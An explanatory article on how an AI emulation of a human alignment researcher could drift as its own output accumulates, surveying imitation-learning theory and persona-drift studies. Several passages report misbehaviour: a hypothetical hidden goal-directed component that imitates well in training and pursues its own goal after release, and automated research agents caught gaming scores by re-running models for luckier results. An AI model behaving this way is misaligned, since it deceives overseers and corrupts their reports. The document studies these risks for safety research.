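# Drift of an emulated researcher as its own work accumulates

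## What an emulated researcher is and how its own work comes to shape it

An emulated researcher is an AI system that imitates one human researcher closely enough to do research the way that person does. The human is the *original* and the AI system is the *emulation*, whatever technique produces it. A developer might give a general-purpose language model the original's papers and notes and instruct it to work as she would, or might train the model on that material. Training a model to reproduce the behaviour in a set of demonstrations is called imitation learning.

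The idea comes from alignment research, the part of AI safety that looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know* says that many AI companies mainly plan to automate this research. It also describes the standard worry that people who do not know how to solve a problem will train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Emulation partly addresses this worry. Developers would copy the way a good researcher works and revises her views, then let the copy work for longer than she could, or run several copies.

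The discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a post on handing safety work to AI systems, gives a concrete example in which an AI would simulate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doing three months of work. That simulation would build a simulator of Yudkowsky working for six months, and later simulations would cover 12 months, 24 months and eventually many decades. Small steps matter because they keep each simulation's conditions close to those its predecessor could check. Several three-month copies might together match the output of one six-month copy, and ten of them might verify that a six-month copy was as competent as it should be.

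The proposer acknowledged that small errors at each step could compound, but answered that faithful simulations would watch for them and that a varied population of simulations could catch one another's faults. This answer assumes that the simulations stay faithful, since copies that had all changed in the same direction would be bad at noticing the change. Another participant objected that adding parallel workers does not speed up some kinds of work, and that each copy can pass on only a little of what it knows to the next. The proposer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best one and had been described mainly to find where people disagreed. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI "actress" to play him successfully without her becoming dangerous. The proposer also found that outcome plausible, and thought that most of the work left for humans was preventing it in the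 early simulations.

### Why the safety case needs a close imitation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that imitation learning has a safety benefit, because the system tries to produce only what safe humans would produce. It also sees no reason to expect a purely imitative model to be more capable than the people it imitates. If so, an emulation is useful because it can work longer hours, run as many copies, and cost less. Long runs are therefore part of the proposal, and any change that builds up over them bears directly on whether it works.

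*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the fullest defence of imitation on safety grounds. It examines six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human.

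Most of the six opposing arguments involve some component inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. In one, a hidden goal-directed component imitates well during training so that training leaves it intact, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component would have little reason to believe its actions have effects outside its own computation, and that training would gradually remove it, because merely approving a good imitation doesn't improve accuracy. Another argument, which they trace to the writer Gwern Branwen, is more relevant to long runs. An imitator might treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. They answer that the training text came from humans on Earth, so the imitator should prefer that explanation unless somebody deliberately sets up the story, and that a human author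 could not write a working plan for world conquest anyway. The second part of this answer holds up better over a long run than the first, because after months of work most of the recent text an emulation sees is its own.

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation against the concern that it could cause human extinction, and their defence only requires the imitator to remain recognisably human. A laboratory that wants to rely on a particular researcher's judgement about alignment needs much more. An emulation could lose her scepticism about weak evidence, or her habit of abandoning bad ideas early, and still behave like a human. The laboratory would then have no more reason to trust it than to trust a stranger.

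*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a formal version of the same dependence. It studies an imitator that learns from a demonstrator while acting, and proves an upper limit on how likely an event is under the imitator if the event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. If the demonstrator would rarely cause "dangerous" events, the imitator is therefore relatively safe too. Cohen and colleagues note that this is hard to guarantee because, outside the special case of environments that restart, a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Their imitator can also ask the demonstrator questions, which it does less often as it learns. A project that leaves an emulation to run alone for a year, because the real researcher has no time for it, gives up that source of correction.

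The protection also weakens once developers add another training objective. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to earn reward, commonly with a penalty for straying from a trusted model's behaviour. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail as a safeguard when the trusted model is a predictive imitation. An emulation that developers keep training for research success would need a separate safety argument.

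### Automated researchers that imitate nobody

Alignment research can also be automated without imitating a particular person. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They set teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to repair one measurable fault at a time, such as deception or a tendency to flatter the user, in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the project paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

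Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a human supplies the starting idea. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, gave one to each of 30 new runs, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Both groups read the same published research beforehand, so the comparison tests only whether a human should set the direction, not whether human ideas are useful at all.

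A smaller experiment tracked what happened to the human ideas. The teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Some teams received no human idea, some shared one, and some received five different ones, with seven runs of each kind. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues sorted every proposal into one of eight families of method and measured the spread in bits, where 3 bits would mean a team used all eight families equally. Teams with five different ideas started with a wider spread than teams with one shared idea, 1.9 bits against 1.5, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.

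So a person's contribution at the start of a run can quickly fade from later work. The parallel with emulation is loose, though, because each seed was a single written proposal, the instructions let the agents abandon it after a fair trial, and no agent tried to behave like the proposal's author.

These results make it hard to argue that imitating a human yields better research on problems with a reliable score. They affect the argument from trust less. Chen and colleagues limit their findings to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that humans find hard to supervise. They also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by re-running the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Clear rules and a fixed scoring procedure helped their monitors catch it. Without either, a laboratory has to depend more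 on the character of whoever does the work, and the purpose of emulation is to reproduce the character of a known person.

### Where the history accumulates

Two bodies of material shape an emulation. The *record* is the material by or about the original researcher that developers use to build the emulation. The *history* is everything the emulation has read, written and concluded since it started. The record is fixed, while the history grows every day.

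R, a fictional researcher, has a record of 2 million words of papers, notebooks, reviews and letters. Her emulation writes 20,000 words a working day, counting drafts, notes and reports of results. This output can accumulate in three places.

One is the *context window*, the text a model can take into account when producing its next output. It holds the emulation's drafts and results alongside its instructions and whatever part of R's record the developers have loaded. Suppose the window holds 500,000 words. R's record is four times that length, so the emulation works from a selection, and 25 days of its own writing would fill the window. Long before that, developers would turn to *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. If the emulation writes the summary, its own account of the work replaces the drafts and results. Unless developers make further arrangements,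 everything in the window is lost when the session ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that a language model by default does not remember an earlier conversation when a new one begins.

The emulation can get around that limit by writing its conclusions to files in one session and reading them in the next. Anthropic's automated researchers began each iteration in a fresh session, with a memory file that recorded what the agent had tried and how it had scored. The five agents on a team also read one another's results in a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on flattery, the share of the possible improvement that the team achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they treat the figure as suggestive because they ran each condition only once. People can read and correct stored notes, but a mistaken conclusion in them can also spread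 to every copy that opens the file.

A model's *weights* are the numerical parameters, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers can update them by training on the emulation's own outputs, called *self-generated fine-tuning data*. A change in the weights affects every later session, whether or not the relevant text is in the model's context. Developers can't delete the change like a line in a file, but they can restore a saved earlier version. Updating the weights is one way to achieve *continual learning*, which means lasting gains in knowledge and skill made while a system is in use. Whether the result would still count as imitation is disputed. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* attributes any such learning to the code that runs the updates.

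Material also moves between these places. A guess that R's emulation makes in a draft on Monday can enter the notes on Tuesday as a finding, return to the context window each morning after that, and end up among the examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

The growth of the history is simple to calculate. After *t* working days the emulation has written 20,000 × *t* words, and its share of the combined material is

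share = 20,000*t* / (2,000,000 + 20,000*t*) = *t* / (100 + *t*).

After 10 days, the emulation's own writing is 9% of the total. After 100 days it has written as much as the whole record contains, so its share is one half. After 250 days, roughly a working year, it has written 5 million of the 7 million words, or about 71%. Ten copies that pooled their output would reach one half in ten days. These figures understate the emulation's history because they leave out everything it reads.

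However, they measure shares of the available words, which can differ from shares of influence. Developers can reload the same core of R's papers every morning, keep the emulation's drafts out of its training data, or give her own sentences extra weight. These measures might keep R's emulation from changing much in a year. Without them, even a small amount of early output could matter a great deal if every later session started from it.

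### Three sources of change

A *persona* is the recognisable pattern of style, traits, opinions and ways of working that a model displays. *Drift* is any change in the emulation's persona over its run, whether good or bad. *Fidelity* is how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original's under a stated standard of comparison. The standard matters because comparing the emulation with R as she was when the record closed is different from comparing it with R after another year of work. Most of the available measurements concern models that play fictional characters, stand in for survey respondents or act as ordinary assistants, so applying them to an emulated researcher always requires a further inference.

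Drift can come from imitation error. No record captures a person completely, and an emulation that misjudges R slightly on its first day will build on its own misjudgements.

Drift can also come from the underlying model. Developers usually build an emulation on a language model that already has a *default persona*, the assistant character it shows when no one has assigned it another. Drift towards that character is called *reversion*. In R's emulation, it might show as growing politeness or the loss of her more unusual opinions.

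The remaining source is learning that R might have done herself. She would have changed her mind about parts of a problem after working on it for a year, and an emulation that never changed its mind would be a poor likeness of a working scientist.

The three can look alike from outside. Suppose that on day 200 R's emulation gives up a line of research she has defended in print for a decade. It may have misunderstood her reasons from the beginning. The model beneath the persona may lean towards the more conventional view. Or its 4 million words of work may contain a result that would have persuaded R as well.

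## What happens when an imitation treats its own output as evidence

Each page that R's emulation writes becomes part of what it reads before writing the next. Basic probability implies that this feedback would do no harm if the imitation were perfect.

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the pages R might produce over a year. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole sequence is a product of predictions for single pages, each of which takes the earlier pages as given:

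P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A predictor that gets every factor right can build the sequence one page at a time. It draws a first page according to P(x₁), then a second page given the first, and so on. Each possible year of work then comes out exactly as often as R would have produced it. If R had a 10% chance of noticing a fatal objection in March and dropping her project, the emulation does the same in one run in ten. By December the emulation may disagree with much of what R has published, but R could have changed in the same way with the same probability. This works only if the emulation reads its own pages, because otherwise it would write December's pages without taking the earlier months' work into account.

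Even a perfect emulation samples only one of R's possible careers, so it may not reach the conclusions she would have reached. The emulation is also based only on her record. Suppose the record makes it 60% likely that she distrusts small experiments. In 60% of runs, the emulation writes a page dismissing a small experiment, and its later pages stay consistent with that one. If R does distrust small experiments, the other 40% of runs produce a coherent researcher who fits everything in the record but differs from her.

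### Slips that lead away from the record

No trained system gets every factor right. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why small errors can grow out of proportion over a long run. Training tests an imitator on situations the expert got into, but once the imitator acts for itself, its own actions determine which situations it meets. One error can put it in a situation the expert never met, where the demonstrations give no guidance and further errors are more likely.

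The worst case is easy to derive. Let ε be the chance of a slip on any one step while the emulation is still in the sort of situation R would be in, and let T be the number of steps. If it never recovers, a slip on step *t* spoils that step and all the later ones, which makes T − *t* + 1 bad steps. Adding up over every step at which the slip could happen gives

expected bad steps ≈ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

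With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the emulation makes 0.1 slips on average and loses about 50 steps. If it recovered within ten steps of a slip, the average loss would be about one step. About 90% of runs contain no slip, and the others lose roughly half their length. Doubling the run to 2,000 steps doubles the expected slips but roughly quadruples the loss. If a step is a page of 400 words, R's emulation gets through 1,000 steps in 20 working days.

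*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result as a bound. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, an imitator with error rate ε in the expert's situations has a total loss over T steps at most T²ε higher than the expert's. The bound can't be improved in general, because some problems do produce quadratic growth. One is Kääriäinen's 2006 sequence-prediction example. The exact formula that Ross and colleagues quote for it gives about 47 mistakes with the numbers above.

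Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add her answers to the training data and train again. The imitator therefore learns what the expert would do after the imitator's mistakes. If a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the loss when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the excess loss is at most *u*Tε, with ε now measured in the situations the imitator reaches. As long as *u* stays small, the excess loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Applying this to an emulated researcher would require R to find time to read the emulation's drafts and write the next page of some of them.

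Later theory suggests that recorded demonstrations alone may be enough in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained with log loss, which penalises an imitator more heavily the less probability it gave to what the expert actually did. Language models learn from text in the same way. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

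8 × S × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where S is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could have learned, and *n* is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the run has no separate place in the formula. If every step can earn up to one point then S equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof uses the chance that the imitator and expert disagree anywhere in a run. The loss is at most S in a run with any disagreement and zero otherwise. In the worked example, the chance of disagreement is about εT, or 0.1, and the quadratic growth came from holding ε fixed while T increased. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, longer demonstrations keep this chance from rising as runs get longer, so the error per step has to shrink. This is plausible when one set of parameters governs every step, because a longer demonstration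 then gives more evidence about the same rule.

Language models meet that condition, but an emulated researcher would probably not meet the others. R would not write the same page twice, and when an expert behaves partly at random and the task has rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length, even if the imitator can question the expert during training. The imitator must also be able to represent the expert exactly. If even its best available policy makes some errors, the loss from those errors can again grow quadratically, although a stricter measure of the mismatch, taken over whole runs, avoids this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case when the model cannot represent its expert. It leaves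 open whether access to the expert would help.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues are consistent with this. Their experts were neural networks, and they gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert. Loss did not increase significantly with longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow with length in a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert. Research seems more like the bracket task, since a researcher often has to settle questions raised many pages earlier.

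R has also had only one career, so her record provides only one full-length demonstration. Developers could divide it into a few dozen finished projects and treat each as a demonstration. Any guarantee would then cover only runs about as long as one project, but the proposed emulation would work for much longer.

### Acting without the knowledge behind the act

An imitator can predict its expert perfectly and still go wrong when it acts, if the expert knew something the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and explains it with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of her games that leave out what she was told.

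When the model watches an expert play, it first gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. It then sees the expert open box 1 and correctly concludes that the prize is there. When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. In every game it has seen, the player who opened box 1 found the prize, so the model treats its own choice as it treated the expert's and predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is still one half.

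This is consistent with the chain rule, which lets a perfect predictor read its own output safely only if it generates the whole sequence, including the contents of the box. If the model also made up what it found, it would always make up a prize, and the result would be a faithful sample of an expert's game. But the expert's choice depended on where the prize was and the model's does not, so the model finds a frog half the time when it opens a real box.

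Many choices in research depend on knowledge that isn't written down. R writes "the effect is real" in her notebook after checking the controls, and the record may include the sentence but not the check. Her emulation can write the same sentence at the same point merely because it is a likely one. When the emulation rereads the page a week later, the sentence looks like evidence that somebody checked the controls. If the effect isn't real, the emulation can stay consistent with the page and keep repeating the error. Consistency is less of a problem when the unrecorded factor is one of R's tastes, because the result is at least a person R could have been.

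The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causation for setting a variable from outside. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the system observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

action read as evidence: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

action read as an intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

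The second line leaves out P(*a* | θ), the term that makes the choice itself count as evidence. After choosing to open box 1, the model still gives the prize a 50% chance of being there until it looks inside. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The emulation could still read its drafts and build on them, but it would no longer treat a claim in a draft as evidence that R had grounds for making it.

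The problem disappears when the emulation can see the hidden fact, and it matters less when observations are rich enough to reveal the fact anyway. An emulation that keeps raw data beside its conclusions is therefore better protected than one that keeps only conclusions. The remedy is harder to apply because it requires knowing what caused what, and a plain next-token predictor does not treat text it wrote itself differently from other text. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a system to treat its own actions as interventions if it uses counterfactual error signals, which are based on what the expert would have done instead. Somebody has to supply those signals, so this remedy, like DAgger, may well need the expert's time.

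### When a page counts as evidence of its writer

The hidden fact can also be who is writing. A language model has learned from text by many people, so to continue a document well it has to infer from the page what sort of writer produced it. When an emulation of R makes that inference from its own pages, the result can make its later writing more or less like R's.

A simplified case shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the writer is either R or a generic assistant, and that R's pages often have a recognisable mark, such as an explicit attempt to break her own argument. A page has the mark with probability 0.8 if R wrote it and 0.3 if the assistant did. The emulation initially assigns a 95% probability to the writer being R.

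If the imitation is an exact Bayesian reasoner and samples from its own predictions, the first page has the mark with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775. A page with the mark raises its confidence in R to 98.1%, and a page without it lowers that confidence to 84.4%. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 95%, and it stays there however many pages follow.

Individual runs drift away from 95%, though, because each page makes one writer look more likely and the next page leans towards that writer. Every run eventually settles on one of the two, about 95% of them on R and about 5% entirely on the assistant. The emulation makes no reasoning error in the runs that end as the assistant, because its initial 5% doubt has become a 5% chance of being somebody else throughout. A laboratory that starts ten independent copies has about a 40% chance that at least one ends up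 as the assistant.

Now suppose the emulation is an imperfect mimic. It judges pages by R's true rate of 80%, but the pages it writes bear the mark only half the time. It is easiest to follow the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of R, which start at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A page with the mark adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and a page without it subtracts ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. At a rate of one half, the average change is

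0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ −0.136 per page,

so the average log-odds reach zero, where the two writers are equally likely, after about 22 pages. R's emulation writes that much in less than half a working day. Single runs vary widely around the average, but the direction is clear, and the decline speeds up. As the assistant becomes the likelier writer, the emulation writes more like the assistant, and the mark becomes rarer still.

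| Share of the emulation's pages with the mark | Average change in log-odds per page | Where this leads |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (R's own rate) | +0.53 | Growing confidence in R |
| 60% | +0.09 | Slowly growing confidence in R |
| 56% | 0 | Break-even |
| 50% | −0.14 | Even odds after about 22 pages |
| 30% (the assistant's rate) | −0.58 | Even odds after about 5 pages |

The break-even rate of about 56% is well below R's 80%. An emulation that produced the mark on 60% of its pages would have lost a quarter of the habit and would still grow more certain that it was R, so its confidence is a poor guide to its fidelity. A small difference in skill can also have a large effect. Emulations at 60% and 50% would look much alike on the first day, but the first would then grow more certain that it was R and the second less certain.

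The table also suggests that genuine pages by R can counter the drift. Each one adds 0.53 to the log-odds on average, which cancels about four pages written at the 50% rate. The pages have to be new to the emulation, since an exact reasoner gains nothing from counting the same page twice. Starting a fresh session would also restore the original 95%, unless stored notes or training on the emulation's own pages carried the change over.

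If the emulation treated its own pages as interventions, its probability for the researcher would stay at 95% whatever it wrote, and each page would have a 5% chance of coming from the assistant. A run of 1,000 pages would then contain about 50 scattered pages from the assistant, whereas the exact Bayesian version produces a run written entirely by the assistant one time in 20. The average number of assistant pages is the same, but scattered pages look safer for a laboratory because a reader can compare them with the researcher's pages around them, which is impossible when the assistant wrote the whole run.

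The example shows which quantities determine the outcome, and developers could measure some of them. The 22-page figure is not a forecast, because real pages contain hundreds of overlapping clues and an instruction to write as R may be much stronger than a 95% starting belief.

### What language models do with their own samples

The steady average of 95% depended on exact Bayesian reasoning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models reason this way about examples in their context window. Their test uses the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions do not shift on average when it fills in missing data for itself. For example, if a medical trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, a model can predict the last patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for the other 49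 patients without results. Any one set of invented results may change the prediction, but over many sets the changes should cancel, because the model has received no new information.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, ranging from a small version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, on data with known answers, though GPT-4 took only some of the tests. In the simplest test, they showed a model 50 results from a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the sequence many times. They compared the continuations with a 95% confidence interval from a reference Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the interval when the continuations were 25 results long, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent at 100 results. In a test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, where the models saw 100 values and generated 50, every model except GPT-3.5 departed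 clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed in a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

The growth with length is the most relevant finding for a long-running emulation. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations short because in early trials the models often went badly wrong over long ones. They point out that a model with a small chance *p* of leaving the Bayesian path at each step has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* chance of leaving it within *m* steps. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 63% over 1,000 steps.

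Still, these models date from 2023 or earlier, and research differs greatly from coin flips. The order of R's pages carries information, unlike the order of the flips, and her habits might change as she learned. Developers could run a similar test on an emulation over a stretch too short for much learning, by starting many runs from the same record and comparing how often R's mark appears on page 1 and on page 100. In the exact Bayesian example both figures would be 77.5%, and a steady fall from page 1 to page 100 would point to feedback from the emulation's own writing.

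A failed martingale test does not show which way a model will move. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently make more mistakes after reading their own mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. This makes the error rate climb during a run, but it is milder than the worst case behind the T² formula, where one mistake ruins everything after it.

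The task was deliberately simple. A model received a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

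The length of the context might have caused the decline by itself. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length affected larger models less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. They still got worse as the share of errors rose, so a bigger model alone would not solve the problem.

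Reasoning before each answer did solve it, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained to think first were equally accurate on turn 100 however many of the earlier answers in their history were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the earlier reasoning had been removed from the context, which made each turn more independent. When the team read the models' reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

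Two other remedies worked less well. Telling the model to check its earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context window and introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, but that suits a task where the model needs only the latest total. An emulated researcher that could no longer see its failed experiments would probably repeat them.

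Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents. They judged that it resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These are manual judgements of runs that had already failed, so they do not show that the early errors caused the later ones.

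The result for thinking models is encouraging for an emulation built on a current model, but it may not carry over to judgement. The models could ignore their wrong answers because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in their context. An emulation can likewise redo a calculation if it still has the data. But to judge afresh whether R would have trusted a noisy result, it needs R's own writing, and after a few weeks the emulation's pages may have pushed most of that out of the context window.

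## What long sessions do to an assigned persona

An emulation can lose the researcher's manner long before its own output pushes her writing out of the context window. Several teams have measured changes in style, traits and character within a single long context, but they studied fictional characters, simulated students and ordinary assistants rather than emulations of a real researcher.

### Characters that fade during ordinary tasks

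The experiment closest to an emulation is in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), where seven language models played eight characters from film and television, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. A system message, an instruction at the head of the context, described the character. Each model then went through more than 100 rounds of conversation, each made up of one user message and one reply.

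In one kind of conversation, an interviewer asked about the character, for example about a favourite book. In the other, the messages were requests that real users had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

Testing a model at many points in many long conversations would be very expensive, so the team used a method they call dialogue conditioning. They generated each long conversation once, cut it at ten evenly spaced points from the empty start to the full length, and put each cut version in front of every test question. The score after *k* rounds is then

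score(*k*) = average over test questions *x* of *s*(*f*(*p*, *h*ₖ, *x*)),

where *f* is the model, *p* the persona description, *h*ₖ the first *k* rounds and *s* the scoring rule. Only *h*ₖ changes from one cut to the next, so a change in the score must come from the conversation. The same procedure without a persona description gave a baseline.

A language model rated the replies for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user was asking for help with tasks. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also moved away from the reference values for their characters and closer to the answers each model gave without a persona. These changes happened even though the fullest context took up only about three quarters of its model's window, and most took up about half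 or less.

The models' vocabulary shows that they reverted toward their baseline behavior. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished replies in character from baseline replies. For Gaston, the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, one such pattern was the word "Magnificent", while "As an AI" was typical of the baseline. Over the conversations, the in-character patterns became rarer and the baseline patterns more common. By the end, the search found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% confidence interval about 37% to 46%). Larger models lost less of their characters, but even the largest lost a statistically significant amount.

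Models in character generally followed instructions less well than the baseline and were more willing to answer harmful requests. In the interview conversations, both differences shrank over time as the characters faded. A laboratory that monitored only task performance and refusals might therefore mistake the gradual loss of R for an improvement.

R's emulation may well lose its persona at a different rate, because it draws on a very long record, while each character rested on a short description. The task conversations also switched between topics such as cookery and travel, whereas a researcher may stay with one problem for months. The judge was imperfect, although it agreed substantially with one author on 250 ratings (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

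The design also doesn't show how much of the loss came from the model's own replies, because each cut contained both the user's requests and the answers to them. A recipe written in a slightly flat voice might have made the next reply flatter, as the theory of self-conditioning would predict, or the requests might have caused all of the loss. A test like the one Sinha and colleagues ran on arithmetic could separate the two effects by keeping the requests and replacing the earlier replies with ones written fully in character.

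### Fading attention as an explanation

The best-known explanation for this kind of loss comes from Li and colleagues in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They found significant drift from an instruction within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that attention decay contributed to it, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Attention is how a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. The weights add up to a fixed total, so a persona description at the start shares that total with more and more text as the session goes on.

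If every word received equal weight, a 1,000-word description of R would have 4.8% of the weight (1,000/21,000) after one working day of 20,000 words, and 0.5% after ten days. If the developers had loaded 250,000 words of R's papers instead, her writing would still have 56% after ten days. Real models weigh words very unequally, but the comparison suggests that an emulation built on a large body of text would be better protected against drift than a character built on a short description. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, guarantees the system message a minimum share of attention however long the conversation becomes.

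Later work suggests that attention decay is an incomplete explanation, though nobody has ruled it out. Li and colleagues had two models talk to each other, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that this mixes the effect of length with the effect the models have on one another. Their own results suggest that content matters as well as length. Models drifted from their assigned characters faster in task conversations than in interviews, even after the team controlled for the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They still consider it plausible that a growing context dilutes the persona description.

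### Real working sessions and the default persona

A more direct test of the role of content keeps the length fixed and replaces the text with something meaningless. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 real working sessions, donated by 29 people, in which an AI agent edited files and ran commands for a user, sometimes over thousands of steps. Most were programming sessions, and eight were research or manuscript writing. The models had no character to play, so the paper studied their default persona.

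The team's method, snapshot-then-probe, copies a session at some point, asks the copy an unrelated question and then throws the copy away, which leaves the original session undisturbed. The model also receives the same question after filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the answer fully fits the default assistant. The drift gap for model *M* at step *t* is

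Δ(*t*, *M*) = average over questions *p* of [*J*(filler, *p*) − *J*(session, *p*)],

where *J* is the judge's score. For instance, one question asks for the model's favourite programming language. After filler, a model may reply that it has no preferences and score 3. After a real session it may simply choose Python and score 0, which makes the gap on that question 3.

In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations each answered five questions about themselves as programmers, nearly all of them at 12 points in one long session. Seventeen of the 23 had an average gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models with complete data, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. Factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested, so the session had not simply made the models worse at answering.

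These scores do not translate directly into fidelity, because the scale rewards the wrong behaviour for an emulation. R has favourite methods, so an emulation that denied having any would already have reverted to the default persona. The scores are still relevant to emulation because they show that ordinary working material can change how a model presents itself, and not necessarily towards the default persona.

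Drift can also appear very early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was close to zero at step 5 and reached 0.68 by step 25, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. When Ding and colleagues followed Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly later.

That flat pattern doesn't rule out slow growth over a much longer history. The probes normally used a fixed stretch of about 30,000 characters, perhaps 5,000 words, which leaves little room for anything to accumulate. Runs with untruncated sessions also showed almost no change from beginning to end (+0.01), but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18.

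The particular events of a session seemed to matter little. When the team shuffled a session or substituted an unrelated one, the models shifted about as much as they did after the real session. So if R's emulation has become blunter after a month of work, this may be because it has been reading working notes, regardless of who wrote them or what they concluded. Developers could check this by giving a fresh copy a month of somebody else's notes and asking it the same questions.

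Compaction, which saves space by summarizing the session so far, did not reliably undo the shift in the model's manner either. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the team had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful change.

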